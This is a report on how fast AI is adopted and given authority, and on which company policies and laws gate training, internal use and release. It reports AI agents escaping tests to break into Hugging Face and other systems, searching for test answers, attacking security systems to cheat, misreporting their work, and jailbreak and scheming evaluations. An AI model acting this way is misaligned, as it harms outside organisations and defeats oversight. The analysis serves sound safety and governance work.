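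The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence that a system can take access. Claude reached the internet through a connection people had left open, then got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Much of the time, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. But the oldest of the three, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The newest stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three separate accidents.

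### Connections people had made, and limited damage

Supporters of Narayanan and Kapoor can read the same events as evidence for the pair's safety argument. The models could act only because people had given them tools and run them on networks with some route to the outside. OpenAI says that if its present monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The ChatGPT software and instructions also had a large effect, which supports the same argument. Neither safeguard requires solving alignment, and both resemble the outside controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

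The damage was also small by the standards of ordinary data breaches. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK. Australian officials said the Medicare website held aggregated statistics rather than individual patient records. By comparison, a 2022 breach at Medibank, an Australian health insurer, compromised data on about 9.7 million current and former customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

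But the damage was limited partly because of what the agents were looking for. At Hugging Face, they gained the equivalent of administrator control over several groups of servers and used it to search for test answers. A person who directed similar agents to destroy or steal data could have done far more damage with the same access. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable ability soon. The small losses in 2026 are therefore better evidence of what these agents were trying to do than of how much damage such agents could cause.

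The argument that outside controls work also depends on companies using them. Before July, OpenAI already had monitors that could have caught the attack, but it had not applied them to the tests in which it ran models with reduced safeguards. California's complaint says that in the later training run, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, much faster than the months it took to find most of the earlier cases. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

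OpenAI has since agreed to let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. This moves some outside checking to before release, as METR had urged in 2025.

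A company can't remove the danger by skipping tests, because it needs them to decide whether a model is safe to release. The deployment-gap argument relies on these tests as one of its safeguards, yet at least two of the four cases happened during them. Anthropic now says that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in. It also sees a trade-off that the field hasn't settled. Internet access makes a test more realistic, but it also makes it possible for the model to affect real systems during the test.

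## How fast AI is being adopted and given authority

In the break-ins of 2026, AI agents took access that nobody had granted them. Usually, though, AI systems get their access from people, and the deployment-gap argument assumes that people grant it slowly. Published figures seem to support almost any view of how slowly. About a quarter of American firms use AI, yet more than three quarters of American workers may be at firms that do. In mid-2025, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users chose its "thinking" models on a given day. These figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because people use the word "adoption" for at least four quantities. For a hospital doctor, they would be:

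- **Access:** whether she could use an AI system, for example because her hospital has bought a licence.
- **Use:** whether she has used it at all in some period, such as the past two weeks.
- **Intensity of use:** how often she uses it, and for how much of her work.
- **Delegated authority:** what the system may decide or do without her approval, such as ordering a blood test.

A doctor could consult a chatbot all day and still make every decision herself, while a system that ran for only a few seconds a day could have the authority to order tests for all her patients.

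### Access and use

Access has spread fastest. *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed more than one billion active users in July 2026. OpenAI did not say over what period it counted them. TechSpot thinks it probably meant weekly users, since the company had already announced more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Only about 50 million of those 900 million paid for a subscription.

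The best source on AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The Bureau asks whether they used AI in any of their functions in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultant Kent Applied. If the share kept rising at that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in about three more years.

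The Bureau has changed its question twice, so older and newer figures may not be comparable. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which gave much lower figures. In October 2026, an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", though the form includes an explanation of the new name. The first two results with that wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change seems to have had little effect.

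Firms have also become better at predicting their own use. In 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI six months later. By November, 25 percent were, slightly more than predicted.

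The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how many people work with it, because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau's survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for their jobs. A survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

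Allen attributes much of the gap between 18 and 78 percent to the survey of executives giving more weight to large employers. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's own answers by employment and gets only 32 percent, so weighting accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points. Much of the rest probably comes from who answered and how they understood the question. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau may think the question covers only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI. He treats the 78 percent as an upper bound on the share of people with access to AI tools at work.

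Survey results for small businesses can depend even more on who answers. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 people who had completed a Goldman Sachs programme for business owners. The Census Bureau's figure for American firms with fewer than 50 employees is between 21 and 24 percent. Owners who sign up for a programme on growing their business are probably keener than most to try new tools.

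### How much people use it

According to Allen's figures for November 2025, 35 percent of American workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week, but only 12 percent had used it every day. Daily use had grown by about a third in a year. The executives in the third survey most commonly reported using AI themselves for up to an hour a week.

An hour is 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week, which is within the range Narayanan gives in his slides. He says 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but it accounts for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. His figures date from August 2024, when fewer people used AI at work than do now.

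The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. This objection is fair, as a doctor might need only a minute to ask a chatbot about a diagnosis and then change a patient's treatment based on the answer. But hours of use still matter for the claim that AI is transforming work in general, because a firm can't have reorganised itself around a tool its staff open once a week.

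Most firms that use AI have not built it into much of their business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reported that 63 percent of the Goldman Sachs alumni who used AI did so daily, but only 18 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

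### How much authority they give it

None of these figures measures how often people let AI act without their approval, though those in the Census Bureau's working paper come closest. Around the end of 2025, 66 percent of firms using AI used it only to help workers with their tasks, not to replace what they did. So at most about a third of those firms, or roughly 6 percent of all American firms, had handed whole tasks to AI.

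Classifying AI use as automation or augmentation could overstate or understate the authority AI has. A firm that uses AI to transcribe calls has automated a task without giving AI authority over anything important. The Shenzhen system that filters alarms for grid dispatchers would count as augmenting their work, although it controls which alarms they see.

People use agents to act as well as to answer questions, so the adoption of agents also indicates how fast AI is being given authority. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that companies with at least $1 billion in revenue are moving from experiments with agents to wider use much faster than smaller companies.

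McKinsey ran the survey online in May and June 2026. It drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, and 36 percent of respondents worked for companies of that size, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Of the respondents at those companies, 54 percent said their company was scaling AI of some kind across the business, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026*. Fewer respondents reported scaling agents in any particular function. Across companies of all sizes, 12 percent reported doing so in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing.

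These numbers measure how widely companies use agents, not what the agents may do without approval. One company could give every employee an agent that drafts emails but require the employee to send each one. Another could run a single agent that pays suppliers without approval. McKinsey's categories would place the first company ahead in adoption, even though its agents have less authority.

In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74 percent of small-business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. But only 18 percent used agents, so in most of these firms a person still has to act on what the AI produces.

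To measure delegation properly, researchers would have to count the actions AI takes without approval, and record how much harm each could do and whether anyone could undo it. An agent that switched power lines a dozen times a year would matter more than one that sent customers a million automatic replies.

### "Deployment is not diffusion"

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the slogan "deployment is not diffusion" to argue that AI is spreading much more slowly than people think. They argue that what matters is how many people use a new capability, for how long and for what, not how many have access to it.

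They object in particular to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram or Netflix. People can try a chatbot in two months, they argue, but can't reorganise their work around it that quickly. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. That part of their case is now weaker, since ChatGPT later passed 900 million weekly users. Their point about reorganising work doesn't depend on the number of users, and the figures on business functions support it.

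Narayanan and Kapoor also think adoption feels so fast because new AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to. In the 1990s, people got used to the internet while waiting for computers to become cheaper, perhaps by trying it at work or at a friend's house. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

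Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models in ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. These models, also called reasoning models, work through a problem at length before answering. The figure comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who gave it for free users only in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, it was 7 percent. Subscribers are such a small minority that Narayanan and Kapoor's figure is probably still close to right for users as a whole.

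With the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model for the user. Altman announced that daily use of thinking models had risen sharply, to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of Plus subscribers. Narayanan and Kapoor count this increase as a success for building better products.

However, the increase also weakens the case that slow diffusion protects people. Most users had gone without thinking models because they had never changed a menu setting, not out of caution. Once OpenAI removed the need to choose, use among free users increased at least sevenfold. A company can end this kind of delay by redesigning its product, which leaves regulators and institutions little time to prepare.

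### How many doctors rely on chatbots?

The two sides also cite different figures for doctors' use of chatbots. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

The 76 percent comes from a 2024 poll by the news site Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. Only doctors who already used general-purpose language models could take part, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), so the poll doesn't measure how many doctors use chatbots. It also had only 107 respondents, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024).

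The 12 percent figure comes from a 2024 American Medical Association (AMA) survey that asked doctors in general which uses of AI they had incorporated into their practice. It is for what the AMA called "assistive diagnosis", which could include specialised tools as well as chatbots. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 17 percent.

Verasight's *Physicians Survey* covered "clinical decision support", which is broader than diagnosis. O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026) cites an estimate by OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool that answers medical questions.

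| Survey or estimate | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, 2024 | 107 doctors who already used general-purpose language models | Using them in clinical decisions | 76% |
| AMA, 2024 | 1,183 doctors | Assistive diagnosis | 12% |
| American Medical Association, 2026 | 1,342 doctors | Assistive diagnosis | 17% |
| American Medical Association, 2026 | The same 1,342 doctors | Summaries of research and standards of care | 39% |
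| Verasight, 2025 | 840 doctors | Clinical decision support | 21% |
| OpenEvidence, 2026 | Nobody; the company's own estimate | Using its tool every day | 40% |

The share of all doctors who used general-purpose language models for clinical decisions in 2024 was probably well below 76 percent. In that year's AMA survey, 48 percent of doctors said they used AI in their practice. If the same share used general-purpose language models, and 76 percent of those doctors used them for clinical decisions, the total would be about 36 percent of all doctors. This estimate is rough because the AMA also counted tools such as transcription software, while some doctors may consult ChatGPT without thinking of it as part of their practice.

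However, the 12 percent figure understates AI's influence on treatment. A doctor who reads an AI summary of the standard of care may treat a patient differently because of it, and use of such summaries has tripled since 2024. The AMA's headline figure, that 81 percent of doctors use or are aware of AI in their practice, should also be read with care, because 9 percent of all doctors said only that they were unsure what their practice offered.

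Both sides describe doctors using AI in much the same way. Scott Alexander, a doctor and member of the AI Futures Project, says that he and his colleagues often enter a treatment plan and ask the AI to check it for warning signs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such second opinions sensible because even an unreliable AI can help catch errors. The doctor still makes the decision in both accounts, and 97 percent of respondents in the 2024 poll said they did at least some checking of the model's answers. The dispute over the 76 and 12 percent figures is therefore about doctors' use of AI, and settling it would not show how much authority they have given up.

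Checking may become less effective if doctors lose the skill to do it. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 70 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, while 28 percent had that concern about themselves.

### Hospitals and courts

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative institutions, and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. A doctor can open ChatGPT on a phone without the meetings, contract and staff training that a hospital goes through when it buys a sepsis tool. The project also cites a 2024 study in which AI use among lawyers rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year.

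The Census figures also show that health care is not especially slow to start using AI. In early October 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used it, compared with 24.6 percent of all firms. By Kent Applied's count, AI was about twice as common in outpatient services, such as doctors' offices, as in nursing homes and other residential care.

In these professions, caution affects what people let AI do much more than whether they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage a doctor from leaving a decision to ChatGPT. A lawyer who files an AI's draft remains responsible for it, and a judge still decides the case. These rules can still work when use grows rapidly, because they govern who is responsible for a decision. They work less well when the professional approves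 the AI's suggestion without really considering it, since the record would still name the professional as responsible.

### Software and AI companies

Software developers face fewer formal barriers of this kind. In a 2024 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, cited by the AI Futures Project, 62 percent of programmers said they used AI to help write code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code.

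*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, developers were merging 2.09 times as many pull requests per person as before the order.

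As the title indicates, they concluded that review had trouble keeping up. This is likely, because if engineers submit twice as many changes to the same reviewers, each change gets half as much review time unless the reviewers spend more of the day reviewing or let AI do part of the job. The company's management ordered engineers to double their output, but a firm would face similar pressure if its rivals dropped review.

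The doubling may exaggerate the gain, since engineers with a target for pull requests have a reason to split their work into smaller requests. The results come from one company that was already keen on AI, so they can't show what is typical, but they show how quickly a determined employer can increase the amount of work its people have to check.

AI companies have handed even more of their work to AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Over those six months, the share of American firms using AI at all rose from about 18 to 23 percent.

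Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The share of code that Claude wrote measures how heavily Anthropic uses it rather than how much authority it has, since an engineer can still review every line. Leading research is closer to delegated authority, although Anthropic says humans supervised this work. The figure doesn't show how often the supervisors changed or rejected what Claude proposed.

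OpenAI's own figure is higher. According to Abdullahi, the company's coding agent, Codex, produces 99.8 percent of the tokens (small chunks of text) that OpenAI's models generate across the company each week. This shows that OpenAI's staff now use agents far more heavily than ordinary chat, but it greatly overstates the agents' share of the company's decisions, because an agent may write thousands of lines while testing a program and a manager can cancel a project in one sentence.

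Even with these reservations, the companies' reports support the AI Futures Project's claim that AI companies are among the first to rely on their own models. Other companies appear to be some way behind, judging by McKinsey's figure of 10 percent for agents in software engineering. The AI companies that made these reports are also the ones whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

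### Governments and armed forces

The AI Futures Project expects the other most important adopters to be politicians, their staff and the military. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees said they used AI "daily or several times a week". The survey again measures how often people use AI, and most of a government employee's tasks are no more dangerous than anyone else's.

Its most vivid example is the tariffs President Trump announced in 2025. Several news outlets reported that an AI might have produced the formula for setting each country's rate, because four popular models suggested the same odd calculation when asked for a tariff policy. The government denied it but would not say who had done the calculation. If the story is true, a single conversation with a chatbot affected trade with much of the world, without any department formally adopting AI. But nobody has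 confirmed it, and a person could also have come up with a crude formula.

As evidence of military adoption, the AI Futures Project cites contracts worth $800 million that the United States Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. In the project's *AI 2027* scenario, this didn't happen until late 2026, so the military was buying access earlier than the project expected. The contracts don't show whether the military uses the models to write reports or choose targets, and the project says it doesn't know the details.

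Business surveys can't fill that gap, and armed forces have good reasons not to publish what they let AI decide. This is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that high-stakes users are cautious comes from civilian life. Their critics can show that armed forces are spending money on AI, but not that they have given it command of anything.

### When the average matters and when one adopter is enough

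Some harms grow with the total amount of use. If AI replaces workers, the effect on national wages depends on how many employers use it and for how much of their work. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe also depends on how widely AI is used, because people keep their bargaining power while most employers and governments still need them. For these harms, the Census Bureau's 25 percent and the low figures for intensity are reassuring about the next few years. Figures weighted by employment are a better guide, though, because the unweighted ones would be less reassuring if the firms that had adopted AI employed most people.

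Other harms can start with one organisation. The attack on Hugging Face needed only one developer with capable agents and a badly isolated test. A system that tried to take control would need only one place to start, and a leader planning a coup would need AI in only one army. Such harms can happen even while most hospitals are still deciding whether to buy AI.

Suppose that 10,000 organisations could connect an agent to something dangerous but only 100 do, so adoption in a survey would be 1 percent. If each of those 100 independently has a 1 percent chance per year of an accident that spreads to others, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If adoption doubled to 2 percent, the expected number of accidents would double from one a year to two, but the chance of at least one would rise only to 87 percent. Most of the risk of a first accident would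 therefore be present before surveys showed significant adoption.

These numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that accidents spread, but many accidents don't. If one clinic let an AI prescribe drugs without review, it could badly hurt its own patients, but patients elsewhere would be safe unless other clinics copied it, which malpractice claims would discourage. The boldest adopter determines how soon everyone else is at risk only if others have to follow it, as firms might when a rival cuts its prices by dropping review, or if its actions can affect people who never chose to deal with it.

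AI companies and armed forces meet that second condition more easily than hospitals do. An AI company's agents can reach other organisations through the internet, and a military system can act on people in another country. Average adoption figures are therefore least informative about the places where a single mistake could do the most harm. It would be more useful to know what each organisation in those places lets its most capable systems do without approval, but the public currently learns this mainly from the organisations themselves.

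## Which step each existing rule controls

Companies and governments already require checks before some of the steps between training a model and relying on it. How well a check protects people depends on what the developer must show, who judges the evidence, and what happens if the evidence falls short. As of late 2026, most of these checks are set by company policies, which the company itself writes, applies and can change. Laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to publish these policies and report accidents. Few rules allow anyone outside a company to stop it from going ahead with a step.

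### Before and during training

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that 12 AI companies had published by December 2025. Under most of these policies, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and must add safeguards once a model crosses a set capability threshold. All 12 policies provide for safeguards on released models, but only eight give conditions for halting development.

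OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it covers. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented route. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

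OpenAI may develop a High model under suitable security, but must have safeguards against severe harm in place before releasing it. A Critical model needs those safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had therefore accepted, before the break-ins of 2026, that a capable enough model could do severe harm without being released.

Its first Critical model was Astra, which it released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find flaws that the software's makers don't know about in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

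OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and to begin monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers, so a company in a hurry would have a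 reason to do less of it.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers didn't know about. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer once the browser opened a file.

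The case shows a limit of capability thresholds, because OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical by testing a model that already had the ability. At that time, some of the work on Astra was not secure enough for that level. OpenAI also judged its own evidence. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company may take such decisions to its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

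### Safety cases for training

OpenAI now also wants a check that applies whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. On 29 September 2026, it published guidelines for making a safety case before and during reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them.

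According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, a developer would have to show that its training does not reward the model for cheating, that its containment survives attacks by partly trained versions of the same model, and that its monitors catch dangerous actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. The developer should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that would block further progress.

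These guidelines don't cover internal use or release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft would be hard, because AI systems behave in new ways as they gain new abilities.

By November, OpenAI had turned part of this aspiration into a working control. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. A system called Control Room gives each job a number, and whenever the job needs more output from the model, the computers running the model check that the job still has permission. If a monitor orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, no research job gets any output.

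This makes it hard for a researcher to skip the gate by accident, but it doesn't fix a bad safety case. The September training run had a safety case, but the agent still got online. After that failure, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home's *OpenAI reveals a close call with an out-of-control model*.

### What the law adds to a company's own policy

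California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, gives company policies some legal force. The clause that METR quotes requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In it, the developer must explain how it defines its capability thresholds and how it decides whether a model has crossed them.

But the company chooses the thresholds, and it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The state doesn't approve training runs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

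A company can loosen its own limits on development, as Anthropic has. METR listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy among those with conditions for halting development. Version 3.0, in effect since February 2026, relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy therefore limits development least in a close race, when a company has the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

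### Before internal use

A model usually gains a great deal of access when a company's staff start using it. IT Home reports that OpenAI employees can then let the model reach more of the internet and of the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model during training, but once staff start using it, the company has to rely more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

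OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that passed the existing tests and then failed in new ways when a limited number of staff used it. The safeguard worked in this case only because OpenAI could still withdraw access. It did so, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access.

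Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to third parties. Internal use is not deployment, but a large developer's framework must still address catastrophic risks from it, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks.

A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-ins of 2026 fell far below that threshold. Developers must also report a loss of control to the state, but that category covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. It would not apply if a company lost control of an agent that then broke into another firm's servers without physically harming anyone.

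OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. It covers models the company has released and "in some cases" internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If so, OpenAI could probably drop some of its safeguards on development without breaking the law.

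European law leaves a wider gap. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't apply to internal research models or to testing before a model reaches the market. According to the summary of his argument in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, accidents in test environments may therefore fall outside the rules altogether. He finds that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms and search engines to manage certain risks, doesn't help much either, because an internal model usually isn't part of the regulated service. Other lawyers might read the AI Act more broadly, especially if a company's internal model is essential to a product it sells.

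### Recommendations for internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed ways to fill this gap in April 2025. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues looked at industries in which a product can do serious harm before anyone sells it, such as those that handle dangerous microbes or develop new chemicals and pesticides. They found that the rules there often require risk assessments, limit who may have access inside the organisation, and give regulators information that the public doesn't get. They recommended that AI companies:

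- extend their safety policies to internal use, and first test whether a model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend;
- decide which employees may use the most capable models and under what conditions, with more access for those who need it;
- set up a team and a separate board to oversee internal use and enforce the policies;
- tell selected staff and government agencies what a model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has, before internal use begins;
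- prepare emergency plans with governments in case all of this fails.

These recommendations are for companies, so following them is voluntary. The paper suggests that governments could offer help with energy and security in return for information.

OpenAI has since adopted something close to parts of this list. It reviews models before internal use and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Apollo Research, which published the paper, is one of four organisations examining OpenAI's models. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, a team of six will spend four months checking, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert the company during internal use and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts.

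OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but objects that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors can make a bad decision harder to hide, but their study lasts four months and doesn't require every new model to pass an assessment.

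### Before release

More rules apply to release than to any earlier step. To release Astra, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards dealt with both people using the model for attacks and the model taking unauthorised harmful actions.

To test for the first danger, OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one in 12 got past Astra's refusals, OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

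OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving models very hard hacking tasks and leaving them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the tests resembled an accident OpenAI already knew about, so they are weaker evidence of how models would respond to temptations it hasn't thought of.

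OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra, but not with all its capabilities available to everyone. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. A single model can therefore have several release gates, one for each group of users, but only if the developer keeps the weights private.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed at the release gate. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also from Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release but hopes to train the same underlying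 model further for future products.

Governments have limited say over a model's release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the United States government is asking companies to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. The government doesn't plan to publish the details, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model must meet or what would happen if it did badly. Semafor's writer doubts that anyone could certify a model as safe, and thinks the main benefit is that the government learns early what new models can do.

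In California, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, but it doesn't need the state's approval. EU law requires more. As Huijts describes the AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. But companies don't need a licence first, and regulators mostly check compliance once a model is on the market.

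Some companies want stricter laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called in September for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said the company would support state laws until Congress acts. National requirements based on capability could apply before a model's release, but only if Congress wrote them to cover development and internal use.

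### Before a particular job

Rules on use are often much older than rules on AI models, and some of them can keep a product off the market. The maker of a medical device that needs authorisation must give the FDA evidence that the device is safe and works for a stated purpose. If the FDA refuses, the company can't legally sell it for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of barrier in mind, but it doesn't cover many clinical tools, and it didn't cover Epic's sepsis warning. It also doesn't apply when a doctor consults a general chatbot, because nobody has sold the chatbot as a medical device.

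A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires weapon designs to leave commanders and operators appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The word "appropriate" could also allow a person to approve targets faster than they can examine them. The EU's AI Act does not provide an outside check because it exempts systems built only for military use.

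Power grids have no equivalent of the FDA for AI. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in supplying electricity. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, the AI's supplier will have to manage the system's risks and design it so that people can oversee it, but for this use the supplier generally assesses its own compliance.

### The Playbook applied to the control room

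The *Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025) offers a way to decide what an AI system may do in a particular job. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on which abilities would allow a system to escape human control, or on how strong those abilities would have to be. A rule that waits for a model to cross a capability threshold may therefore set the threshold in the wrong place. They propose limiting things people can decide now:

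- the **deployment context**, meaning the task and the place where the system does it;
- its **affordances**, the tools and connections that allow it to affect the world;
- its **permissions**, the actions it may take with them.

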